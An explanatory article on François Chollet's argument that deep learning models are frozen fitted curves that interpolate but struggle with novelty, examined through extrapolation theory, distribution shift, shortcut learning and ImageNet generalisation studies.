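# Deep learning models as static curves, and why novelty outside their training data is hard for them

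## The argument that a fitted curve cannot handle novelty

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Engineers set the weights by fitting the function to examples, and in most uses they don't change them afterward. Image classifiers, translation software and the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots mostly work this way. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras deep learning library, has argued since 2017 that such a function can only reuse what it learned from its examples, and so fails on anything sufficiently new. He explains the argument in full in the third edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python* (2025).

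### Training, inference and frozen weights

A deep learning model is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input (such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt), θ is the full set of weights, and the value of f is the output. The simplest case is a straight line, f(x; θ) = ax + b, whose two weights, the slope a and the height b, determine the whole line. A parametric curve is any function whose weights determine its shape in this way. Neural networks have many more weights than a line. The smallest version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, has 124 million, and current models have billions.

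Training starts from a fixed set of n examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with the right answer yᵢ. For a language model, xᵢ might be a stretch of text and yᵢ the word that comes next. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output falls from the right answer, and training looks for the weights with the smallest average loss over the set:

θ* = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Nobody can solve this directly for millions of weights, so the training program starts with small random values and improves them gradually. It runs the model on a batch of examples, computes the loss, and shifts the weights slightly to lower it. *Deep Learning with Python* illustrates this last step with a single weight. The loss is 0.5 when the weight is 0.3, 0.6 when it is 0.35, and 0.4 when it is 0.25, so the weight should go down. Testing each weight separately would take far too long, so the standard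 method, gradient descent, uses calculus to find the right direction for all of them at once. It requires that small changes to the weights produce small, predictable changes in the output, and this smoothness is why Chollet calls the result a curve.

Inference is the use of the model after training. During inference the model is frozen, meaning that its weights θ stay at θ* and only the input x varies. Before release, developers test the model on examples they kept out of training, but these usually come from the same source as the training examples. In statistical terms, both sets are samples from one probability distribution, the training distribution. A good test score is therefore evidence of how the model will perform on similar inputs.

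A fitted function will not necessarily do well even on those. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet notes that a network can fit a training set of handwritten digits even if the labels are shuffled, so that an image of a 3 may be labelled 8. The network memorises the pairs but does no better on new images than it did before training. Chollet attributes successful generalisation to the structure of the data. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ different values, but only a tiny portion of these look like digits, and one can morph one digit into another through a series of images that all still look like digits. Mathematicians call a connected surface of this kind a manifold. If the training examples cover it densely, a smooth curve through them will also give sensible answers between them. This is called interpolation, and in Chollet's account it is all that a deep learning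 model does.

### The argument in four steps

Chollet's case in *Deep Learning with Python* runs as follows.

1. A curve fitted to data stores information. It is "a kind of database".
2. The database is static, because training sets the weights and inference leaves them frozen.
3. A static database permits only retrieval, which for a model means recognising or generating patterns very similar to those in its training data.
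4. A situation unlike the training data therefore defeats the model.

Chollet had worked out the database comparison for language models in a 2023 post, *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, which lists two differences between an LLM and an ordinary database. An LLM's contents lie on a continuous curve, so a user can retrieve blends of stored items that nobody put there. It also holds procedures as well as facts. His starting point is word2vec, a 2013 system that represented words as lists of numbers, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly "queen". In his view, an LLM contains millions of much more elaborate operations of the same type, which he calls vector programs, such as rewriting a passage in the style of Shakespeare. A prompt works as a search query in which one part selects the program and another supplies its input. He says this is "only a mental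 model" and that others are available.

Retrieval in this sense can produce a sentence that no one has written before, and Chollet accepts that interpolation can be creative, but he does not count constructing a new program as retrieval. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he distinguished two things that people call reasoning. The first is finding a suitable template in memory, putting in the new values and running it. The second is assembling a program on the spot from pieces of existing ones when no stored template fits. He said that LLMs do the first and are very poor at the second. In in-context learning, a few examples in the prompt change what a frozen model does, and Chollet interprets this as retrieving functions that the model already contained.

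He illustrates the conclusion with an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and he says its training data contained no sofas. He claims that, in general, an LLM's success depends on how familiar a problem is and not at all on how complex. He supports this with trick questions to which early chatbots gave stock answers.

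Patel pressed the objection that a big enough training set would leave nothing unfamiliar. Chollet replied that the world has no fixed distribution to sample from, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world changes from day to day. He conceded that where conditions do stay the same, memorisation can automate almost anything.

Two of the four claims, that a model stores information and that its weights stay frozen, describe how engineers build and run most models. The claim that a model can only retrieve is an interpretation of what happens inside it. The conclusion is a prediction, and Chollet told Patel that it would count against this prediction if there were a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is truly novel relative to its training data.

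### From the 2017 essay to the 2025 edition

The first version, *The limitations of deep learning*, appeared on the Keras Blog in May 2017, before LLMs, and does not mention databases. Chollet described a deep network as a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations mapping one space onto another. He argued that most computer programs have no practical equivalent in that form, and that a network can learn those that do only from a dense sampling of inputs and answers. For example, he said no amount of data would train a model to read a product description and write the corresponding software. Coding models have since made that example out of date. The 2025 edition gives the same explanation after a different example, adding two numbers written out as digits.

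The essay also introduced a distinction between local and extreme generalization, and the textbook now has three levels:

- **Local generalization** is coping with new inputs that stay close to the training data, along lines of variation that the developers anticipated. A classifier of cats and dogs handles a new photograph taken from another angle.
- **Broad generalization** is coping with situations nobody anticipated, within a single domain. Chollet's examples are a self-driving car that is safe in any traffic and a domestic robot that can walk into an unknown kitchen and make coffee.
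- **Extreme generalization** is adapting to situations never met before with little or no new data. People landed a rocket on the moon in a few attempts because they had physics to work from; a network learning the launch parameters by trial would, he estimates, need thousands or millions of launches.

Chollet places deep learning at the local level, and human beings at the extreme one.

In 2019 he used the distinction to propose a way of measuring intelligence. According to the summary in *PotARCin* (2026), his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. On this definition, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer can increase skill by adding training data. The paper came with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Reasoning models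 now score close to the maximum on its first version.

Others still make the argument in strong terms. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (November 2026) describes an LLM as a "statistical interpolator" and defines its limits partly by a convex hull, the region containing all the training data, represented as points in space, and every straight-line blend of those points. Chollet's boundary is slightly different because his interpolation follows the curved surface on which the data lie. He notes that a straight average of two digit images is usually not a digit.

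### Four things that "novel" can mean

The argument depends heavily on what counts as new, and the literature has no agreed definition. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) argues that a text should count as novel only if it repeats neither the wording nor the meaning of anything in the training data. That test applies to a model's outputs. For the inputs and tasks a model faces, at least four cases need to be distinguished.

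In covariate shift, the inputs are unfamiliar but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. In the notation of *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language systems, the input distribution p(x) differs between training and test, while p(y|x), the probability of an answer given the input, does not. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) creates a clean example by adding typos to a corpus of machine-written children's stories that has essentially no spelling mistakes. The stories are otherwise the same, but a model trained from scratch on the originals has seen practically no misspelt words. The paper uses this small setting because it is hard to say what lies outside the training data of an LLM trained on much of the internet.

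In concept shift, the relation between input and answer, p(y|x), itself changes. Chollet's example in the Patel interview is a self-driving car moved from the San Francisco Bay Area to London, where people drive on the left. An empty two-way street may look much the same in both places, but the correct side to drive on is different. Being better at recognising streets doesn't help the car choose the correct side unless it has some sign that the rule has changed. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) notes that researchers have done significantly less work on generalization under concept shift than under covariate shift.

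One kind of novelty is a new combination of known parts. Chollet's 2017 essay mentions picturing a horse wearing jeans, where only the pairing is new. The leopard-print sofa could be another example. Chollet treats it as an unfamiliar input because the classifier had seen no sofas, but for a classifier trained on plain sofas, it would combine a known shape with a known pattern.

When a task is wholly new, the solver must first work out what to do. In an ARC puzzle, for example, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, and must infer the unstated rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes handling new tasks as generalizing beyond the training distribution "at the level of tasks instead of samples".

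Chollet holds that a situation with nothing in common with past experience would defeat any intelligence, including a human one. His kaleidoscope hypothesis is that the world's apparent variety comes from recombining a fairly small number of elements, as a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few glass beads. Accordingly, each ARC puzzle has a new rule built from notions that a young child already has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The difference between a new combination and a new task is therefore a matter of degree. When Chollet says that deep learning models cannot handle novelty, he mainly means that they cannot recombine familiar elements for themselves during inference.

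### The weights, the model on a prompt, and the system around it

The claim that the store is static is true of any frozen model if "model" means the weights alone.

When a model runs on a prompt, its weights θ stay fixed, but its output also depends on the input x, which can contain information that did not exist when training ended. When an LLM writes, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Frozen weights alone therefore do not show that a running model cannot handle novelty, and the argument rests on the claim about retrieval. Patel raised the case of Google's Gemini 1.5, which translated a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after receiving a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet replied that he assumed the model had found the required template somewhere in its vast training data and reused it.

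A network may also be part of a larger system that includes search procedures, tools, stored notes and other software. Chollet himself describes two such systems in *Deep Learning with Python*. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined trained networks with a hand-written search through possible moves. Waymo's self-driving cars keep a three-dimensional model of their surroundings, which the networks update constantly. That model changes even while the networks' weights stay fixed, so a premise about static storage in the networks does not apply to the car as a whole.

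Chollet now makes an exception of this kind for language models as well. "In 2024, everything changed," he writes, referring to the spread of test-time adaptation, his term for methods that let a system reason or learn during the test itself, using the problem it has been given. Some of these methods search through many lines of reasoning or candidate programs. Test-time training adjusts some of the model's weights on the examples in the problem, so the model is no longer frozen. Chollet says that such systems handle novelty better than static models, and that one of them, OpenAI's o3, was the first AI model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to reason through problems for which one has no stored method. He still says that base LLMs, which predict text without extended reasoning, lack this ability. In the same chapter, he qualifies his summary of deep learning's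 limits by saying that the models cannot put together new programs at inference time "on their own".

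## What a fitted curve does away from its data

On Chollet's account, a model should give sensible answers between its training examples and unreliable ones elsewhere. This is simple enough to check by hand in small networks. The examples constrain the model's function near them, but infinitely many functions pass through the same examples and differ elsewhere. A trained model's behavior far from its data therefore depends on its design and on how training set its weights.

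### Fitting x² at three points

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a fixed formula called the activation function. One of the most common is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. The graph of ReLU(x − 1) is flat up to x = 1 and then climbs with a slope of 1. When a network adds several such units together, the graph is made of connected straight segments, with a corner wherever a unit's total crosses zero.

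Suppose the training set contains three examples of y = x², at x = 0, 1 and 2. The right answers are 0, 1 and 4, and a network with two units gives all three exactly:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

The fitted curve is fairly accurate between the examples. At x = 1.5 it gives 2.5, and the right answer is 2.25. At x = 10, beyond the examples, it gives 10 + 18 = 28, and the right answer is 100.

The error between examples has a known limit. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) explains that a straight line joining two points on a smooth curve misses the curve by at most about h²M/8, where h is the distance between the points and M is the curve's largest second derivative between them. For x² the second derivative is always 2, so a gap of 1 gives a maximum error of 0.25, as above. Halving the gap cuts the error to a quarter. Beyond x = 2 there is no such limit. Even if the training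 set covered every point from 0 to 2, the fitted line would have a slope of 4 at x = 2, and extending it would give only 36 at x = 10, where x² is 100.

The examples also don't require the last segment to continue in a straight line. A third unit, c·ReLU(x − 2), outputs zero at all three examples for any number c, so adding it keeps the training error at zero but changes the prediction at x = 10 by 8c. Setting c to −3 makes that prediction 4. Setting c to 9 makes it 100, which is correct, but gives 16 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. Every value of c fits the examples equally well, so something other than the data has to determine c.

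Switching to a different kind of formula doesn't remove the problem. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares x² with the exponential function 4^(x−1). The two are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144.

Developers normally choose between candidate models by testing them on held-out examples. Aguilar and colleagues prove that this is of limited use when the held-out examples come from the same range as the training set. Suppose there are n noisy examples, the noise has standard deviation σ, and two candidate functions typically differ by ε within the range. For any method of choosing between them, there is at least one of the two that the method correctly identifies with a probability of no more than

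Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 25 examples and a gap one tenth the size of the noise, this is about 60%, barely better than a coin toss. More examples or less noise will separate any given pair, but there are always other pairs that lie closer together within the range and still diverge outside it.

### What determines the rest of the curve

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes neural networks' trouble outside their data to how few assumptions are built into them about the process that produced it. A network's architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of its units, is still an assumption, because it limits the functions the network can represent. For example, a ReLU network's graph has a finite number of corners and becomes a straight line once x is past the last one, so no choice of weights can make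 it follow a parabola forever.

Gradient descent then selects one function from the many that fit. In the example, changing c does not change the curve at x = 0, 1 or 2, so gradient descent leaves c at its starting value. If that value was random, the prediction at x = 10 is partly random. Many developers penalise large weights during training, which would shrink c towards zero.

Networks with many units behave more regularly away from their data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies ReLU networks with two layers of weights in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. It proves that as t grows and the input x = tv moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, the slope of the network's output along that line approaches a constant. The slope comes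 within any small distance ε of that constant once t is of the order of 1/ε.

The curve has a finite number of corners, so it must eventually become a straight line. The theorem adds a rate for this change, and in experiments the curve straightened almost as soon as it left the training range. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary finite networks of various depths and widths, then fitted straight lines to their predictions outside that range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation every time. The networks therefore failed outside their data on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

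Many current language models use smoother activation functions such as GELU, for which the theorem was not proved.

Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 units on x² between −3 and 3. It fitted the curve almost exactly in that range, but its output straightened into nearly straight lines on both sides. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

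In the same paper, training a fixed network of twelve units on 150 examples instead of 5 cut the largest error inside the training range from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mostly helped training put the corners in better places.

### When networks do extrapolate

Straight-line behaviour is correct if the true function is a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised networks learn a linear function everywhere, provided the training examples cover every direction from the origin. If one input never varies during training, or is always positive, the guarantee no longer holds. They compare this to a photo collection that shows camels only in deserts and so lacks some combinations of features.

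Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for a fitted curve to be correct away from its data. The architecture must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must determine which of the representable functions it is. A ReLU network can learn |x|, which has one corner, and continue it correctly at any distance if the training range includes the corner. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but a network trained on only three of them will not produce the other forty-seven.

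Designers can meet the first condition by building part of the solution into the architecture. The main example in Xu and colleagues' paper is finding the shortest path through a network of points joined by edges of different lengths. A standard method, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeatedly updates the shortest known distance to each point u:

new distance to u = the minimum, over all neighbours v, of (distance to v + length of the edge from v to u)

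A graph neural network has a similar form, since it repeatedly updates each point using information from its neighbours. If the network is designed to take a minimum over the neighbours, its trainable part only has to learn an addition, which is linear. These networks did well on graphs larger than those in training or with unfamiliar edge lengths. Networks that summed over the neighbours did much worse, because their trainable parts had to learn the minimum too.

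Changing the inputs can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of bodies under gravity, and gave it each pair's mass and displacement already combined as in Newton's law. This added no information, but it made the task nearly linear, and the network's predictions for unseen masses and distances improved.

These networks extrapolate well with frozen weights, but people supplied the minimum and Newton's formula. The results are compatible with a narrower version of Chollet's view, that training alone rarely finds such structure.

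Whether a network can extend a periodic function also depends on its design. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that a ReLU network of any fixed size approaches a straight line far from the origin, and that one with tanh units, which level off like sigmoids, approaches a constant, so neither can continue a wave. They proposed an activation function called Snake, x + sin²(x), which rises steadily with a ripple. A Snake network trained on part of a sine curve continued it at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. On a standard image classification test, Snake did about as well as ReLU.

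A large pretrained model can have built-in assumptions. Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, on a stretch of a sine curve and on a polynomial that stays within about 1% of the sine over that stretch but diverges sharply afterward. TimesFM continued both as sine waves. Its error was about 9% on the sine and nearly 100% on the polynomial.

The same paper reports a test of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, on predicting sin x outside the training range. With the model's weights frozen, replacing the input x with sin x and cos x cut the error from 226% to 0.1%. This is weaker evidence of extrapolation than the drop in error suggests, because one of the new inputs was the function to be predicted.

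### Theory from 2026 that allows extrapolation

Assumptions about the true function can also limit what it does away from the data. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) considers holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one small region determine them throughout any connected region where they remain holomorphic. Polynomials and exponentials are holomorphic, but ReLU(x − 2) is not because it has a corner, so the assumption rules out the arbitrary third unit in the x² example.

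Adcock and colleagues study functions of many inputs, each of which varies between −1 and 1 during training and over a wider range during testing. They prove that for sufficiently smooth functions, the error over the whole wider range shrinks towards zero as noise-free examples accumulate. The range can be wider for smoother functions. Earlier guarantees bounded the test error by the training-range error plus a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, and extra data could not remove that penalty.

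Their theorem for neural networks covers a specially constructed family with tanh units, but they saw a similar pattern in an ordinary training experiment. A network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and its error outside the training range fell as the training set grew, though more slowly than its error inside it.

This counts against the strongest claim in *Exactness at Inference*, that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process behind the data. If the true function is smooth enough, which a user has to know or assume, an approximation can become as accurate as one likes over a limited region beyond the data, though it may still fail further out.

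*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) gives error bounds for two kinds of model simpler than neural networks, and the bounds require no correct answers from the new region. The neural networks in the paper's experiments failed to extrapolate, as in the earlier results.

### Confident answers and cautious ones

Straight-line behaviour can push a classifier's confidence towards certainty as inputs move away from its data, even though it has learned nothing about those distant inputs. The classifier computes a score for each category, and a formula called softmax converts the differences between scores into probabilities. Suppose there are two categories, and that as an input moves away from the data, one score grows as 2t and the other as t. The first category's probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 73% at t = 1 to 99.995% at t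 = 10.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition on the weights, ReLU classifiers become highly confident far from their data in almost every direction. They tested this by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor. A classifier of handwritten digits typically reached 99.9% confidence at a factor of 1.5. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, typically reached it at 8.1.

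Multiplying an image in this way usually pushes its pixels past the brightest value a real image can have. The theorem does not directly cover images within the normal range, where the effect was milder. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence was 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories. Hein and colleagues reduced the 80% to 26% by also training the network to be unsure about noise images, without lowering its accuracy on the original task. Scaling the inputs far enough could still make the network nearly certain.

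In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite tendency. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces or sketches of objects that the networks had been trained on as photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs usually drifted towards one constant answer, which was close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a classifier, that best answer is to give each category a probability equal to its frequency in the training set.

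Their explanation is that training tunes each layer's weights to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer, and the constants that each layer adds come to dominate the output. Those constants turned out to be close to the best constant answer.

There were exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger signals and moved the outputs away from the constant. A model that estimated people's ages behaved as expected on blurred faces, but it gave higher ages when the researchers added speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

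The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues' theorem is about an input moving towards infinity, while Kang and colleagues mostly altered real images or used images in another style. A network can also drift towards the constant answer and remain highly confident. With ten equally common categories, the constant answer is 10% for each, so the fall in confidence from 95% to 80% on house numbers is in the direction Kang and colleagues describe but is still far from 10%. Rocha and colleagues attribute the drift partly to normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within bounds. These layers cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks without them.

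The constant answer is also no closer to being correct, but it can be safer if the designers make it a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each possible action in a task where the reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten categories, the average reward for picking any given label is −3.5, so a model whose predictions drift towards the averages will abstain. Their model abstained more often as the images became stranger. An ordinary classifier, trained without that option, almost never abstained.

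### Two meanings of interpolation

In the x² example, it is obvious which inputs lie between the training examples. But researchers disagree about what "between" means for images and text, which have thousands of dimensions.

By one definition, a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates when the point lies outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition models practically never interpolate. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in even one direction, and a space with many dimensions has so many directions that a new point almost always meets this condition in at least one.

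The paper cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the examples unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion examples, and even the small greyscale digit images described earlier have 784 dimensions.

The problem persists inside a trained network, which converts an image into a more compact internal description. Balestriero and colleagues checked this with a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose internal description has 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet and close to zero for CIFAR. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise found that image classification requires extrapolation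 in a space of 64 features, but described its extent as "significant yet limited".

Nearly every test image lies outside the convex hull of the training data, yet models handle many of these images correctly. Lying outside the hull is therefore a poor predictor of failure. This is a problem for *The Novelty Horizon H_N*, but not for *Deep Learning with Python*, where interpolation follows the data manifold rather than the hull.

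This relies on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural data such as photographs or speech occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. One of Balestriero and colleagues' own experiments shows how much the two definitions differ. They sampled points from a single continuous curve that winds through a high-dimensional space. Almost any new point on the curve lies between sampled points, so it counts as interpolation along the curve. Yet the number of examples needed to keep new points inside the convex hull still grew exponentially with the dimensions of the surrounding space.

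### Testing the manifold version

Under Chollet's definition, a model should do well where training examples densely cover the surface, and badly in gaps or off the surface. Testing this requires locating the surface without looking at the model's results. Otherwise the claim explains nothing, because any success can be counted as interpolation and any failure as extrapolation.

Studying what a fitted curve does away from its data is straightforward with artificial data, because the researcher knows the surface and can leave part of it out of the training data. With natural data, one option is to measure how the model relates new inputs to its training examples. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses a measure called the path kernel. Two inputs are similar by this measure if small changes to the weights during training would have changed the model's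 outputs on both in similar ways. The prediction is that a model fails on inputs that depend on weight changes the training examples never required.

In the x² example, changing c has no effect on the output at any training example but a large effect at x = 10, so training never corrected the part of the function that matters there. In the paper's experiment, a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 came to separate those digits clearly by this measure, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. Computing the measure does not require knowing the right answers, so one could in principle use it to flag likely failures in advance.

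Whether an input lies outside the training data depends on how one describes the data. In Aguilar and colleagues' sine experiment, the training inputs ran from −π to π and the test inputs from π to 3π. If each input is described by the pair (sin x, cos x), both sets cover the same circle, and every test input has close neighbours in the training set. A model that learned this description could continue the wave indefinitely while only interpolating. The claim that deep learning models only interpolate therefore implies little about their limits unless one also specifies which descriptions they can learn. The ordinary network in this experiment did not learn the circular description, and its error outside the training range averaged 156%.

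### Sampling densely enough

If models do well where examples are dense, one response is to collect enough examples to cover nearly everything. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, make this case for brains as well as artificial networks. They argue that both fit huge numbers of adjustable connections to huge amounts of experience, without working out the rules behind it. By their figures, a cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 300 million such connections. With enough varied experience, what they call the interpolation zone grows to cover most situations an animal or a model will meet.

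Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It recognised people outside its training set with 95% to 99% accuracy on common tests. Hasson and colleagues think these new faces fall between faces in the training data. They expect FaceNet to do worse on East Asian faces if trained only on Western ones, much as people tend to be worse at recognising faces from groups they have seen less of. They also predict that training it on about 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows, would bring its performance closer to a human's.

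"Direct Fit to Nature" does not dismiss rules. In its parabola example, a model that has found the formula predicts points far outside the data, and a flexible network does not. But this works only if the formula still holds there, and the paper expresses doubt that much of the natural world is so uniform. It also accepts that direct fitting does not yet explain some higher-level human thinking. Chollet's example of the moon landing involves thinking of this kind.

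Sampling a space densely takes many more examples as the number of dimensions grows. Rocha and colleagues note that approximating a general smooth function in d dimensions with an error below ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) straight pieces, and the number of examples needed to place them grows accordingly. For an error of 0.01, that is about 10 pieces in one dimension and 10 billion in ten. FaceNet describes each face with 128 numbers, and at that rate no dataset could cover the space. Its success suggests that real faces vary in much simpler ways than the worst case, as the manifold hypothesis would predict.

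More past examples may not fill the gap where the data have no such structure, or where the situations of interest have not happened yet.

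## How accuracy changes when test data differ from training data

Photographs follow no known formula like x², but researchers often know exactly which pictures an image classifier was trained on, so they can collect new pictures that differ in a particular way and count how many more mistakes it makes. Most of the older evidence comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, which sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Models trained on billions of images from the web now do far better on the same tests, though it is much harder to tell which pictures are new to them.

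### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* a limit on how badly a model can do when its data change. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of one group of people (the source) and then used by somebody else (the target). For a model h that gives yes-or-no answers,

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

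The source error is how often h is wrong on data like its training data. D measures the distance between the source and target inputs. Any two models in the family h belongs to will disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and D is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single model in the family achieves.

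The proof compares h with that best joint model. On source inputs, the rate at which the two disagree is at most the sum of their source errors. On target inputs, that rate is at most D higher. Adding the best joint model's target error gives the bound.

A developer can estimate the distance D without labelled target examples by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse this classifier does, the smaller the distance. The full theorem adds a term for the error in this estimate, which shrinks as the samples grow. Estimating λ requires some target labels.

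Covariate shift, where only the inputs change, affects the bound mainly through D. Concept shift, where the right answers change, can make λ large. Suppose that empty streets in San Francisco and London looked identical and a car only had to decide which side to drive on. Any answer that is right in one city would be wrong in the other, so a model's error rates in the two cities would always add up to 100%, and more training data from one city would not make the model more accurate in the other.

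*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, also lists label shift, where the proportions of the categories change but each category looks the same as before. Suppose a spam filter correctly classifies 99% of legitimate messages and 80% of spam. Its accuracy is 97.1% if a tenth of messages are spam and 89.5% if half are, even though the filter and both types of message are the same.

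The bound is of little use for very flexible models. In the x² example, curves that agreed at every training point could be far apart at x = 10. If a family contains two models that agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, D is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%.

### Shortcuts and the leopard-print sofa

A model can also fail after a modest shift because it learned the wrong cue. Suppose a classifier has to tell two kinds of animal apart. In the training photographs, the background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the animal's shape alone 90%. Training minimises average error, so it favours the background. If the two cues' errors are independent, the background is right about two times in three when the cues disagree, so the most accurate rule is to follow the background every time.

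Suppose that in a new set of photographs, the two animals are equally likely to appear in front of any background. The classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, while a classifier that relied on shape would still get 90%. Researchers call this reliance on the background "shortcut learning".

These numbers also show how loose the bound can be. If the family contains only the background classifier and the shape classifier, D is 36%, because the two disagree on 14% of the original photographs and 50% of the new ones. The shape classifier is the best joint model, with an error of 10% on each set, so λ is 20%. For the background classifier, the bound is 5 + 36 + 20 = 61%, and the actual error on the new photographs is 50%. For the shape classifier, the bound is 10 + 36 + 20 = 66%, but the actual error is only 10%. The bound holds for both, but it is higher for the shape classifier, which makes fewer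 errors on the new photographs.

Chollet's example of the leopard-print sofa goes back at least to Artem Khurshudov's 2015 blog post, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*. Khurshudov gave a photograph of such a sofa to CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and it classified the sofa as a big cat. He also tried several commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's, and none of them recognized the sofa when the picture was turned on its side.

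Khurshudov's explanation is that ImageNet requires a classifier to tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart, and the easiest way to do this is by their coats. A jaguar has large rosettes with a dot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain spots. CaffeNet is a convolutional network, which searches the whole image for small local patterns. Whatever the animal's pose, spots are therefore easier for it to use as a cue than the shape of a body or jaw.

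Khurshudov guessed this from one picture and did not examine how the network worked. The explanation also differs from Chollet's, in which the classifier failed because its training data had no sofas. In Khurshudov's account, leopard-print sofas were too rare for training to penalise the shortcut. Adding more of them would correct the error on those sofas but not on other objects with animal prints.

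There is more systematic evidence for shortcuts based on backgrounds. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites earlier studies in which networks could still predict an object's category after researchers removed the object from the picture.

Shortcuts remain a problem in newer systems. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Under visual changes such as new backgrounds and lighting, a model trained with its method, which discourages shortcuts, had a success rate of 69.1%, compared with 57.7% for the best existing model tested. An ordinary model trained on the same altered images, without the rest of the method, did worse under every type of change, so more varied images were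 not enough on their own.

### New photographs from the same source

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new test set that differed as little as possible from the original. ImageNet's makers had used the image-hosting site Flickr, so the researchers took photographs uploaded there in a similar period. At least ten paid workers checked each one. The researchers then chose ten images per category so that their selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted an image, matched that of the original test images.

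Every model was less accurate on the new test set, ImageNetV2, than on the original, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

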